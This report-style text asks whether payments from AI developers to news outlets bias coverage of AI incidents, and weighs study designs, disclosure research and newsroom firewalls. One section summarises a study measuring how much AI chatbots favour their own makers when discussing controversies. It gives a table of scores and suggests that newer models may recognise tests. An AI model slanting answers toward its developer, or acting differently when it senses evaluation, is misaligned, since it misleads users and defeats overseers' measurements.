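| Folha de S.Paulo, Brazil | Sued OpenAI, then signed a deal with it | May 2026 | Coverage of OpenAI before and after the settlement |
| The New York Times | Suing OpenAI, while Amazon pays it | December 2023 and May 2025 | Separate group for OpenAI, tied outlet for Amazon |
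| Condé Nast's magazines | Meta pays their owner | Reported 30 November 2026 | Coverage of Meta before and after the deal |
| Associated Press | Anthropic pays it | Reported November 2026 | Left out for October, when talks may have been under way |

Folha is an especially useful test case because its financial interest in OpenAI reversed. While it was suing OpenAI, it stood to gain from the company's troubles. The lawsuit ended in May 2026, according to Everything-PR's *AI licensing tracker*, and Folha has since had a deal to protect. If financial ties affect reporting, Folha's coverage of OpenAI should have softened more than that of an outlet that signed a licence without suing first. One newspaper is weak evidence, but more lawsuits may end the same way and provide further cases.

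Confidential deals will cause some tied outlets to be counted as untied. Suppose untied outlets cover 60% of a developer's incidents and tied outlets cover 50%. If a fifth of the supposedly untied outlets have secret deals, that group's average falls to 58%, and the measured gap is 8 points instead of the true 10. A weak result would therefore not be good evidence that payments have no effect.

### What to measure

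Researchers could most simply measure whether each outlet covered an incident. This works best for smaller incidents, because if 95% of outlets cover a major one, there is little difference between them to study. For major incidents, researchers could measure how many hours an outlet took to publish its first article, where that article appeared on the home page, and how many follow-ups the outlet published.

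Any effect of financial ties may be clearest in follow-up stories. Coverage of the largest car recalls lasted up to four months, and advertising affected it most in the month after the recall. A test that counted only the first week of stories about an AI incident could miss a similar effect.

To measure slant, human readers could record which company the headline names, whether the article calls the incident a failure or a discovery, and whether it quotes anyone independent of the developer. They should work from copies with the names of the outlet and the developer removed. The researchers should also choose their main outcome before they see the data, because with ten independent outcomes and no real effect, at least one will look significant about 40% of the time.

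Coverage of launches should be tested in the same way as coverage of incidents. If payments bias reporting, tied outlets should cover the paying company's launches more, and its incidents less, than untied outlets do. An outlet that was just more interested in the company would cover both more, so this pattern would be hard to explain without the payments.

The comparison outlets should resemble the tied ones in country, size, audience and number of reporters covering AI. Researchers would also have to separate staff articles from agency copy, because an untied newspaper that prints an AP article about OpenAI is using the work of a tied outlet.

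### Why incident databases can't supply the list

Taking the incidents from an existing database would be a problem because the main ones depend on the press coverage that the test is meant to examine. *Whose Risks Count?* combined three databases into 9,001 incidents. More than two-thirds came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose monitor groups news reports about the same event. The companies involved reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that the study matched to their securities filings.

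The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly read about an incident in the news and then submit the article. By the spring of 2026, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that one frequent contributor said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time.

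If outlets leave out a developer's incidents, the database will leave out some of them too, and the remaining ones will make the outlets look better than they are. Suppose that three outlets learn of an incident and that each would independently publish it with a probability of 50%. The chance that at least one publishes, so that the incident can enter a database, is

**1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%**

Suppose that all three outlets have deals with the developer, and that these deals lower each outlet's probability of covering an incident from 50% to 40%. The chance that an incident is recorded then falls from 87.5% to 78.4%. A researcher who studies only the recorded incidents will find that outlets without deals covered 57% of them (0.5 ÷ 0.875) and outlets with deals covered 51% (0.4 ÷ 0.784). The researcher will therefore measure a gap of 6 points, when the true gap is 10.

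Incident databases cannot show a gap in coverage of exclusives. If only one reporter knows about an incident, it enters the database only if the outlet publishes the story, so the outlet appears to have covered 100% of such incidents. The databases are therefore least useful for the stories that an outlet can drop most safely.

The AI Incident Database also gains more reports when AI attracts more attention, and may miss more incidents as AI becomes routine, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents. If licensing deals spread during the same years, a researcher could wrongly blame them for a drop in reports caused by fading public interest. Comparing how outlets with and without financial ties to AI developers cover the same incidents avoids that mistake.

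The dates can also be unreliable. *Whose Risks Count?* had to use the date in the database for 865 of the 1,901 incidents it analysed, because the records didn't show when the harm began. The OECD's monitor examines articles in four-day windows, so it may count a late follow-up as a new incident. Researchers could still use the databases to find candidate incidents, but they would need to confirm from another source when each became public and add incidents that never made the news. Official reports would help a great deal if governments published them, even after a year's delay.

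### A grid borrowed from a study of chatbots

*Corporate Loyalty*, a study of AI models, dealt with a similar problem. It compared how 21 models discussed controversies at their own makers and at other companies, using 25 prompts, including questions about whether the author was fair and whether the user should boycott the company. Other AI models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for tone, substance and completeness.

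The researchers arranged the scores in a grid of models by stories and estimated whether scores were unusually high when the story was about the model's own maker. They needed scores for other companies too, because some models are positive about everyone and some companies have worse scandals than others. A result of 0 would mean no favouritism, and 1 would mean that a company's models were as favourable as possible about their maker and as unfavourable as possible about everyone else.

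| Company | Favouritism towards itself | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

There was no clear evidence of favouritism at Alibaba, Meta or Google. The result for xAI, the developer of Grok, is equivalent to about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, which a person talking to one chatbot would struggle to notice. At each of the other four companies, the newest model tested showed the least favouritism, perhaps because developers are reducing it or because newer models are better at recognising a test.

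The same grid would work with outlets down the side and incidents across the top. In simplified form, researchers would estimate

**coverage = outlet baseline + incident baseline + θ × (1 if the outlet is tied to the company involved, otherwise 0) + error**

The outlet baseline accounts for newspapers that write a lot about AI, and the incident baseline accounts for events that everyone covers. The effect of the financial tie is θ. This example uses invented numbers for the share of incidents that each group covered.

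| | Incidents at OpenAI | Incidents at Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets that only OpenAI pays | 50% | 45% |
| Outlets that only Amazon pays | 60% | 35% |

The first group covered OpenAI's incidents more often than Amazon's by 5 points, compared with 25 points in the second group. The 20-point difference combines the effects of two ties, so each tie reduced coverage by 10 points on average. The first group's greater coverage of OpenAI therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's money had no effect.

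Newsrooms are harder to study than chatbots because newspapers choose what to cover and copy each other, whereas the researchers could ask every model about every story. An outlet may also have its own reasons for interest in one company, such as a reporter who used to work there. But an outlet's ties change over time, unlike a model's maker. With enough incidents before and after each deal, researchers could give every pair of outlet and developer its own baseline, as the car recall study did with newspapers and manufacturers.

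A newsroom study would also need a different way of choosing stories. *Corporate Loyalty* took most of its stories from The New York Times and from Hacker News, a site where people in the technology industry share links. That is reasonable for testing chatbots, but a test of newspapers can't take its stories from a newspaper it is testing, particularly one that is suing OpenAI.

The study also gives some support for using AI models to rate articles. The researchers checked whether the models scored answers about their own makers more favorably, and found no detectable bias for any of the seven companies. But the models scored chatbots' answers rather than news articles, so a newsroom study should still compare a sample of the ratings with human readers' ratings.

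### How many incidents and outlets it would take

Each outlet's decision about each incident is one observation, an outlet–incident pair. Suppose that untied outlets cover 60% of incidents and tied outlets cover 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

**n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385 pairs**

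The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a difference of 19 points, like the estimate for bank loans, would take about 105 pairs in each group. Detecting a difference of 2 points, which may be more realistic for a licence at a large publisher, would take about 9,500.

These figures assume that every pair is independent, but an outlet that ignores one AI incident will probably ignore others. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of incidents per outlet and r is the correlation between one outlet's decisions. With 20 incidents per outlet and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 751 pairs, or 38 outlets.

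Adding incidents helps less than adding outlets. With 40 incidents, each group would still need 29 outlets, and no number of incidents would bring that below about 20. Comparing coverage before and after a deal would take even more data because it involves four groups of pairs instead of two. Each group would need about 770 pairs before any correction, although comparing each outlet with itself should recover some precision.

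Finding enough outlets with financial ties to AI developers may be the hardest part. Some of OpenAI's 20 or so partners own many titles, but newspapers with the same owner and the same contract may provide little more evidence than a single newspaper. A study would probably have to combine outlets paid by several developers, which the grid allows. Even then, it would be more likely to detect a large effect than a small one.

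## Does disclosing a financial tie help readers or change reporting?

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy for a financial tie, because the outlet keeps the money and only has to tell its audience. Readers who notice the disclosure might correct for any bias in the story, and editors who have to reveal a tie might turn down the money or take more care. The evidence that readers notice and correct is weak. Disclosure seems more likely to change what publishers and editors do, although no published study appears to have tested that in newsrooms.

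### Do readers notice?

Most of the relevant experiments concern native advertising, paid content made to look like an outlet's own articles. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans ran two of them, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. In one, 242 people read a news story and a native advertisement online. The researchers varied the wording and position of the advertisement's label. Only 17 people, or 7%, realised they had read an advertisement. Participants were seven times more likely to realise it if the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than if it used vaguer terms such as "brand voice".

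The other experiment tracked participants' eyes and found that 40% looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle, and 60% when it was at the bottom. But only 17% of participants identified the article as advertising, which means that many looked at the label without understanding it.

Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, showed 800 American adults an article about mobile banking. Most of them saw a version labelled as paid content from Bank of America, and 9% of those who saw the label recognised the article as advertising.

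| Feature of the label | Version | Readers who recognised the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| | "Paid advertisement from" the bank | 12.0% |
| Visibility | Small, pale grey text | 5.5% |
| | Large text on a red background | 11.0% |
| Bank's logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| | Present | 10.5% |

Chance could explain the difference made by the logo, but not the differences made by wording and visibility. True recognition may be somewhat higher than these figures, because the researchers asked whether there was any advertising on the page, and some people may have thought only of banner ads.

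People who recognised the advertisement gave the publisher a credibility score of 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 from those who didn't. They were younger and better educated on average, so they might have judged it more harshly anyway. But if clear labels do reduce a publisher's credibility, it has a reason to keep them vague. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that some publishers made labels less prominent after advertisers complained that readers were recognising them.

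Readers may find a financial tie harder to grasp than a native advertisement. A native advertisement is an article somebody paid for, while a disclosure about OpenAI means only that the publisher has a contract with the company the article is about. But a full sentence of disclosure inside a story is clearer than the label "partner content".

Disclosures on a separate web page reach very few people. American drug companies must report their payments to doctors for publication online, but *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a website that lists the payments. Sah also helped test a more direct method, in which the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, mailed letters to patients before their appointments if their doctor had received $20,000 or more from industry. Afterwards, 57% of those patients knew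 about the payments. A newspaper that explains its AI deals only on an "about us" page, like the payments website, relies on people to look for the information themselves.

### Do readers adjust correctly?

Readers who notice a disclosure still have to decide how much less to believe. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people can do this, using jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the procedure, which involved 147 students and six jars holding between $10.01 and $27.06.

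1. An adviser examined a jar closely, knowing only that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value.
2. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value.
3. The estimator earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate, but others earned up to $5.50 if it was too high.
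4. Some estimators whose advisers wanted a high guess learned this from a note in large bold type under the suggestion. The others didn't.

Advisers also wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The difference between this estimate and the suggestion shows how much they exaggerated.

| | Adviser wants accuracy, disclosed | Adviser wants a high guess, not disclosed | Adviser wants a high guess, disclosed |
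|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more than twice as much. Their suggestions rose by $4, but estimators discounted them by only about $2.50 more, and that extra discount could be due to chance. The estimators' errors grew, and their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

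People tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar, which complicates this result. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, almost exactly the true average of $18.16. Individual guesses were still less accurate than without disclosure, because they were too high for some jars and people and too low for others. Cain also recalculated the errors using the estimates of advisers who had no reason to exaggerate, instead of the jars' true values. By that standard, disclosure increased the average error from $4.52 to $6.20.

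A second experiment avoided most of this problem by asking 261 people to value four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers disclosed their interest in their own handwriting. Advisers who wanted high guesses suggested about $236,000 on average without disclosure and $255,000 with it, while those who wanted accurate guesses suggested about $204,000. This time the estimators clearly discounted the advice, which improved their accuracy, but Cain found that disclosure affected earnings much as it had with the coins.

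The researchers offer two explanations for the exaggeration, and *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines them further. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

People also struggle to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students whether the population of the United States was above or below a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low, then asked for their own estimate. They warned some students that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The warnings made no significant difference. Readers of a flattering article about an AI model might similarly keep the impression it leaves, even if they see the disclosure at the end.

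The advisers' exaggeration probably matters less for news. Advisers in these experiments earned more if the estimator believed them, but a reporter at a newspaper that OpenAI pays earns nothing extra when readers admire OpenAI, so a disclosure gives the reporter little reason to praise the company more strongly. Readers' difficulty in judging how much to discount what they are told is more likely to carry over to news. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that somebody is lying. A newspaper's bias would usually be subtler, and its reporters might not be aware of it.

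### When disclosure raises trust

Disclosure can make people follow advice they trust less. Sah and her colleagues had a man offer ferry passengers a choice between $5 and a lottery that was worth less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% chose it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they did, passengers trusted him less, but 42% chose it, because they didn't want to insult him or cost him his bonus. In a similar experiment, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest in person, but only 52% did when they learned of it from a third party. Newspaper readers don't have to face the reporter, so they should feel little of this pressure.

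Another of Sah's findings is more relevant to news. She and her colleagues showed young adults a post by a popular lifestyle blogger that praised a flat-hunting website. Some versions disclosed in large bold type that the website had paid for the post. Readers shown the disclosure were more likely to share the post and take its advice, and they thought the blogger had more expertise. Fewer than half of them remembered the disclosure. When the researchers asked people to write down their thoughts about the disclosure, the post became less persuasive, but it was often still at least as persuasive as the version without a disclosure.

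Similarly, a reader who skims past the words "has an agreement with OpenAI" might conclude that the outlet knows the company well. But a blogger's paid post is very different from a report on an AI incident, and nobody appears to have tested this with news.

At the Cleveland Clinic, the letters didn't affect patients' trust in their doctors. Of those who remembered the letter, only 6% said it had changed their opinion of the doctor. Sah suggests that patients want to keep trusting a doctor who would be hard to replace. News readers can switch outlets more easily, so they might react more strongly.

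A disclosure that people can't miss does affect their trust. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) described economics papers to economists and to a representative sample of Americans, then revealed a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28% on average. It fell by 37% if the author had received $10,000 in consulting fees and by 44% for $1 million, so paying 100 times as much made only a modest difference. The company's power over the work mattered more. Trust fell by 52% if a company that supplied the data had kept the right to review the results, and rose by 12% if it had given up that right. If news readers react similarly, telling them whether OpenAI can see articles before publication may be more useful than telling them how much it pays.

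A large fall in trust isn't necessarily the right adjustment. Suppose readers think it equally likely that OpenAI handled an incident well or badly. When it did well, every outlet has an 80% chance of reporting that. When it did badly, untied outlets have a 20% chance of wrongly reporting that it did well, and tied outlets have a 30% chance. After a favourable report from a tied outlet, the chance that OpenAI really did well is

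**0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%**

The figure for an untied outlet is 80%, so readers who ignore the disclosure will be 7 points too confident. Readers who dismiss the article because of the disclosure will stay at 50%, which is 23 points too low. To do better than either group, readers would need to know how biased the outlet is, and a disclosure doesn't include that.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested disclosures of ownership or funding in news. In the closest earlier experiment, published by Poynter (2024), American readers considered an article equally credible whether or not its label attributed it to a non-profit newsroom. That label identified the type of publisher but not its funders.

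Recent research has focused on a different kind of disclosure, in which a newsroom tells readers that it used AI to produce a story. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 40 participants, detailed disclosures reduced trust but one-line disclosures did not. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* also reports mixed effects, from research with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. If financial disclosures work similarly, an outlet that explains its contract in full might lose more trust than one that mentions it vaguely. But many readers already dislike the use of AI in journalism, and that dislike may not extend to a licensing deal.

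### Do publishers and editors behave differently?

Disclosure can work even if readers ignore it, if it discourages people from accepting conflicts of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested this with advisers who knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in and advised people who could see only nine of them. When every adviser stood to earn more from a high guess, disclosure made the advice more biased, as it had with the coins. Advisers overstated the number of filled dots by an average of 92 with disclosure and 29 without it.

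The result reversed when advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. The share who chose the payment that rewarded a high guess fell from 63% without disclosure to 33% when they had to disclose it. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who guessed within ten dots of the correct number rose from 14% to 35%. Most of the advisers who turned down the payment for a high guess gave ethical reasons.

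In a newsroom, the publisher decides whether to sign a deal and the reporter has to accept the decision. The publisher resembles the advisers who had a choice, but those advisers were giving up a possible $10, and a publisher may be giving up $50 million a year. Many publishers themselves announced their deals with OpenAI, so publicity evidently didn't deter them. A duty to disclose might matter more for British publishers that publicly attack Google while privately signing deals with it.

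The reporter resembles the advisers who couldn't avoid the conflict, but professional standards may prevent disclosure from increasing bias. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure made advice more biased where people expected advisers to put their own interests first, and less biased where people expected them to put clients first. Among professional financial and medical advisers, it typically reduced bias. Sah didn't test journalists, but they are supposed to put their audience first, so writing a disclosure might remind them to seek another independent source.

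Laws that require drug companies to disclose payments to doctors have had mixed results, according to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021). After Massachusetts introduced one, doctors prescribed fewer branded antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. They also prescribed fewer generic versions, which is hard to explain if the law only weakened the influence of branded drugs' makers. A federal law hardly changed the average payment but led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors. In states that published the payments, later payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. By analogy, disclosure might discourage newsrooms from accepting small grants and free software without affecting the largest licensing deals.

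People can also avoid triggering a disclosure. Writers of Washington Post editorials about data centres, for example, can do so by not mentioning Amazon or its founder. Where enforcement is weak, people may not disclose at all. Sah and her colleagues examined more than 150,000 posts from leading fashion and beauty blogs and found disclosures in only 346, or 0.2%. They don't know how many posts companies had paid for, but such popular bloggers probably published more than 346 paid posts between them.

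### What outlets tell their readers

Current disclosures leave out much of what readers would need. *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, an Axios story about OpenAI's new grant to the American Journalism Project, ends by disclosing Axios's own deal with OpenAI. The table compares that disclosure with the standard ones that three other outlets printed in their 2025 stories about OpenAI.

| Outlet | What readers learn about the tie | Can they tell who pays whom? | Is there a sum? |
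|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | OpenAI can use part of its archive, helps to fund its expansion into several cities and provides AI tools | Yes | No |
| Associated Press | A licensing and technology agreement gives OpenAI access to part of its text archive | Not explicitly | No |
| The Verge, a technology site | Its parent company, Vox Media, has a technology and content deal with OpenAI | No | No |
| The New York Times | It is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, and they deny its claims | It wants money from them, but readers have to infer this | No |

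All four outlets name the company and describe the tie in the story itself, which is better than doing so on a separate web page. Axios gives the most detail and is the only one to state that OpenAI provides funding. A reader could easily take a "technology and content deal" to mean that Vox Media buys software from OpenAI.

None of the four gives a sum, so readers can't tell a trivial contract from one that keeps a newsroom open. A sentence such as "OpenAI pays our parent company about $50 million a year until 2029, under 1% of its revenue" would be more informative. Publishers may not be allowed to publish this, because most of the contracts are confidential.

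Axios adds that it "has editorial independence", which readers cannot check. A more useful disclosure would state whether OpenAI can see stories before publication or end the funding early, and whether Axios has given up the right to sue.

Disclosures of contracts can also leave out interests that could bias coverage the other way. The AP's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, July 2026) covered the newspapers' copyright case. OpenAI pays the AP, which might encourage gentler coverage. But the AP also earns much of its money by selling news to other outlets, so it has reason to want newspapers to do well. Readers who know only about the OpenAI contract might correct for bias in the wrong direction.

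Ties also change quickly. By October 2026, CNN and Reach had become partners in Google's AI programme and USA Today Co had sued OpenAI, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026). An outlet with several deals and lawsuits needs a different disclosure for each company and has to keep them all up to date.

Trusting News' *How News Works*, a guide for newsrooms, suggests naming both the grant and the organisation behind it, and putting the explanation in an editor's note or linking to it from stories connected to the funding. It also advises newsrooms to explain how they will disclose a tie when they report on a funder. This advice is relevant to AI coverage because a story about OpenAI needs a disclosure more than an OpenAI-funded story about a local school board does.

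### How often do the disclosures appear?

Nobody appears to have systematically counted how often outlets disclose their ties to AI developers. Axios leaves the disclosure out of most of its stories about OpenAI, and NBC News added one to a story only after OpenAI complained.

The closest thing to a count of newsrooms that disclose financial ties is a survey of written policies by the Lenfest Institute and its partners, including the research organisation NORC. CJR reports that 68% of 293 non-profit news organisations had a policy on disclosing funders, while 72% of 138 for-profit newsrooms that had accepted grants did not. The survey doesn't show whether newsrooms followed their policies, and a policy on grants may not cover licensing deals. Still, the results suggest that commercial publishers, which get most of the licensing money, are less prepared to disclose.

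A researcher could count disclosures fairly easily by collecting every story in which an outlet named OpenAI after signing a deal, then searching for the outlet's standard disclosure. Each page would have to be saved on the day of publication, because outlets sometimes add a disclosure later without telling readers. It would also help to record whether the disclosure appears as often in flattering stories as in critical ones, because an outlet that disclosed its deal mainly when criticising OpenAI would seem more willing to criticise a business partner than it was.

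### The story that never ran

Readers see a disclosure only if the outlet publishes a story. Suppose an outlet would have covered 60 OpenAI incidents without a deal with the company, but covers 50 with one. Disclosing the deal in all 50 stories would not inform readers of the other ten incidents. Disclosure therefore doesn't directly protect readers against omission, which may be the most serious effect of a financial tie on coverage of AI incidents.

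A disclosure doesn't show readers whether an editor cut a story from 1,500 words to 400, held it until Friday evening or didn't call an independent laboratory. It may make them suspicious, but they would have to suspect every story equally, including those the money didn't affect.

A public list of each outlet's deals, with dates and amounts, could do more to expose and discourage dropped stories than a disclosure under each article. Few readers would look at the list, but researchers could use it to compare coverage by outlets with and without deals, and competing reporters could use it to look for stories that an outlet with a deal had passed over. Editors who expected these checks would risk more by dropping a story than editors who only had to add a disclosure to published articles.

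## Do firewalls between the business side and the newsroom work?

Disclosure can't reveal a story that an editor has dropped, but a firewall between the business side and the newsroom might stop the editor from dropping it. The firewall whose effects have been measured best, at American investment banks, greatly reduced bias at the banks that regulators had also punished, but strong bias remained at other large banks. The evidence from newsrooms is mostly individual cases in which owners worked around a firewall or ignored it.

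### Four kinds of protection

Suppose OpenAI's licensing deal with a newspaper publisher is about to expire, and OpenAI complains to the publisher about an investigation the newspaper is preparing.

Separate reporting lines would protect a reporter from the executive who sells licences to AI companies, because that executive would have no authority over the reporter's work or pay. The executive therefore couldn't turn a complaint about coverage into an instruction. But the two lines meet, usually at the chief executive, who can weigh an investigation against the renewal of a licence. At Axios, the chief executive himself talked to AI companies about deals.

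If a chief executive interferes with coverage, the editor can cite a contractual promise of independence, like the one OpenAI made when it bought TBPN. The promise helps only if the editor is willing to accuse their employer of breaking it, and it is much stronger if someone outside the company can enforce it.

A board or trust with power over editors can stop the company from firing an editor who refuses to drop an investigation, though the company may still be able to cut the newsroom's budget. Some trusts own the outlet outright, as the Scott Trust owns The Guardian, so the outlet has no outside shareholders to please. But The Guardian still needs income, and it takes part in Google's AI pilot programme.

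The publisher could also limit how much of its revenue comes from any one company. OpenAI could still complain, but the publisher would have less to lose by ignoring it.

Self-censorship is the hardest influence to block, because an editor who knows about the deal can hold back without anyone complaining, even when the newsroom and the business side have separate reporting lines. Editors have less reason to hold back if their jobs are secure and their publisher has many sources of income, but they may still not want to cause trouble for colleagues whose salaries depend on the deal being renewed.

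### The Wall Street Journal's special committee

The Bancroft family controlled Dow Jones, the parent company of The Wall Street Journal, for about a century. When the family agreed to sell to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation in 2007, it insisted on a contract to protect the newspaper's independence. The contract, which News Corporation filed with the US securities regulator, set up a permanent committee of five outsiders, each paid $100,000 a year.

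News Corp can't appoint or remove the Journal's managing editor or editorial page editor without the committee's approval. The managing editor decides which subjects to cover, how long the stories are and where they appear. If News Corp interferes, the editor can appeal to the committee, whose decision is binding. The committee can hire investigators, sue News Corp and publish its findings in the Journal. News Corp also promised that its publications would be accurate and fair, even about its own business interests.

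The contract has two large gaps. News Corp has the final say over the newsroom's budget, so it could shrink an investigations team without interfering with any story. Only the top editors can appeal, which doesn't help a reporter whose own editor has given in to pressure.

The first serious test came in April 2008, when the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned. Murdoch phoned the committee's members only after the decision. The committee said this "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement", according to CJR's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008). But the agreement had no procedure for resignations, and the committee decided it couldn't in practice "unresign" him.

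Brauchli told his staff that the new owners should have an editor of their own choosing and that they had scrupulously avoided imposing political or business views on the coverage. In CJR's *The WSJ's Little Committee That Failed…* (2008), Dean Starkman argued that this missed the point, because Robert Thomson, whom Murdoch had installed as publisher, had changed Brauchli's job so much that the committee should already have stepped in.

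The marketing publication WARC reported that the committee called the process unacceptable but found that editorial integrity had played no part in the resignation. The Dow Jones chief executive, Les Hinton, apologised, and the committee endorsed Thomson as the new managing editor. Murdoch got the editor he wanted within months of taking over. A veto over firing protects an editor who wants to stay, but an owner can get around it by persuading the editor to leave.

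The outcome was predictable from News Corp's history. The company had set up a similar arrangement at The Times of London, and International Business Times' *Dow Jones pact gives group power to OK editors* reports that Harold Evans, a former editor of The Times, said it failed to keep Murdoch out of editorial affairs. The Journal had also told its own readers that the agreement wasn't "some heat shield protecting Journal editors from their new owner", in an editorial that Chait quoted in The New Republic.

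The Dow Jones Special Committee has at least lasted. In 2011, during the phone-hacking scandal at News Corp's British newspapers, it said it had found no evidence of wrongdoing at the Journal (Insurance Journal, 2011). In March 2026 it announced a new member and said that it still had to approve the Journal's top two editors.

### What changed on the Journal's front page

In *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, Archer and Clinton (2017) tested whether the Journal's coverage changed after the sale. Their six assistants read every weekday front-page story and editorial in the Journal and The New York Times from 2007, 2008 and three months of 2004. They recorded whether each one mentioned a political subject, such as Congress, a federal agency or a candidate. The table compares the months of 2007 before News Corp's purchase with August 2007 through the end of 2008.

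| Share of items | Journal before | Journal after | Times before | Times after | Journal's rise relative to the Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page stories on politics | 29.9% | 47.1% | 59.8% | 66.6% | 10.5 points |
| The same, without campaign stories | 29.2% | 45.6% | 58.3% | 63.2% | 11.6 points |
| Political stories on the top half of the front page | 14.6% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 37.2% | 17.0 points |
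| Editorials on politics | 78.9% | 86.8% | 81.9% | 87.6% | 2.2 points |

Chance could explain the difference in editorials, but not the changes on the front page. After adjusting for the time of year, Archer and Clinton estimate that politics' share of the Journal's front-page coverage rose by about 15 percentage points. In a smaller sample, it rose by 21 points, compared with 3 at USA Today and 2 at The Washington Post.

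The 2008 presidential election is a more serious rival explanation than the study allows. In 2004, also an election year, the Journal was 21 points behind the Times during the three months the study covers. After the sale, it was 19 points behind. The Journal may therefore move closer to the Times in any election year, whoever owns it. The result without campaign stories counts against this, but 2008 also brought a financial crisis. The biggest business stories of the crisis were about what the government would do, and the study classes those stories as political.

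The timing supports Archer and Clinton. They count from August 2007, just after the companies signed the merger agreement, but they found that the change wasn't fully visible until December. Pew Research Center's *So, Just How Different Is Rupert Murdoch's New Wall Street?* (2008) counts the new ownership from 13 December. In the next three months, politics and the campaign took up 18% of the front page, up from 5% in the four months before, while corporate news fell from 30% to 14%. The worst of the financial crisis was still to come, but the campaign was already under way. The new owner probably changed the front page, but it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the election.

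The agreement doesn't specify how much politics the Journal should print, so the change alone didn't breach it. The managing editor has authority over subjects and placement, so News Corp would have breached the agreement only by overruling him, and Brauchli said it hadn't imposed its views. Archer and Clinton measured the amount of political coverage, not its slant, so their results can't show whether News Corp kept its promise of fairness.

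A smaller change, in coverage of the media industry, relates more directly to the owner's interests. Such news took up 2% of the Journal's front page in 2007 and then virtually disappeared, Pew Research Center found in a 2011 follow-up. News Corp is a media company, so it might have preferred less scrutiny of its industry. But health and education lost space too, which suggests a general change of priorities. The agreement requires fair coverage of News Corp's business interests but doesn't require the Journal to cover them prominently.

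The same gap applies to OpenAI's contract with News Corp. If News Corp's executives pressed the Journal to soften a story about OpenAI, the Journal's managing editor could appeal to the committee, because the contract is one of News Corp's business interests. But an editor who moved the story off the front page without being asked would break no rule. The editor of the New York Post couldn't appeal, because that right covers only Dow Jones publications.

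### CoinDesk and the banana

In 2022 CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site then owned by a crypto company, helped expose the fraud at the crypto exchange FTX. Bullish, another crypto exchange, bought the site in late 2023 for about $75 million. Bullish promised to preserve CoinDesk's independence and created an editorial committee under Matt Murray, a former editor-in-chief of The Wall Street Journal.

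A year later CoinDesk published an article about Justin Sun, the founder of the crypto company Tron, who had paid $6.2 million for an artwork consisting of a real banana and then eaten it. The article also mentioned his legal troubles. *CoinDesk ownership Bullish fires top editorial staff amid newsroom controversy* (Schwartz, 2024) reports, based on unnamed sources, that Sun's team complained about the tone and that Bullish's chief executive, Tom Farley, then forced the editors to remove the article without the usual retraction notice. Schwartz wrote that CoinDesk's article appeared to be accurate.

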